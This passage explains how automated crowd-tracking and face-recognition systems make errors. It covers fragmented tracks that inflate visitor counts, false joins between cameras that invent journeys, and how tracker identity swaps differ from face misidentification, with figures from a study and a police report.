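Broken tracks can inflate a visitor count even when the detector misses people and so underestimates density. When Nae and colleagues combined SAM 3's detections with BoT-SORT at the most crowded location, the software produced 507 tracks. Human reviewers reduced them to 260 by deleting false tracks and joining fragments. A gate counter that treated each track as a new visitor would have reported almost twice the true number. The video had been reduced from 25 frames per second to five, which makes tracking harder because people move farther between frames. A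 person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 28 centimetres between frames at the lower rate, compared with less than 6 at the original rate.

None of these tests measures whether a system can follow someone from one camera to another. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* points out that MOTChallenge gives people a new number when they leave the view and return. The opinion piece describes a hypothetical hospital where one camera films someone entering the pharmacy and another films a nurse in the lobby six minutes later. If the software joins the two sightings, it creates a journey that no camera recorded. The piece recommends counting wrong joins and broken tracks separately and allowing the software to leave uncertain links unresolved.

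Misidentifying a face is a different error from confusing two people while tracking them. A tracker's number only distinguishes one person from others in the video, while face recognition compares a face with known faces. A tracker can swap two people's numbers without examining either face, and a face-recognition system can give the wrong name to someone the tracker has followed correctly. London's Metropolitan Police classified ten of 2,077 face-recognition alerts as false in its annual report of September 2025. That figure covers only watchlist alerts, so it can't be used to estimate how many people a crowd camera misses or how often a tracker confuses them.
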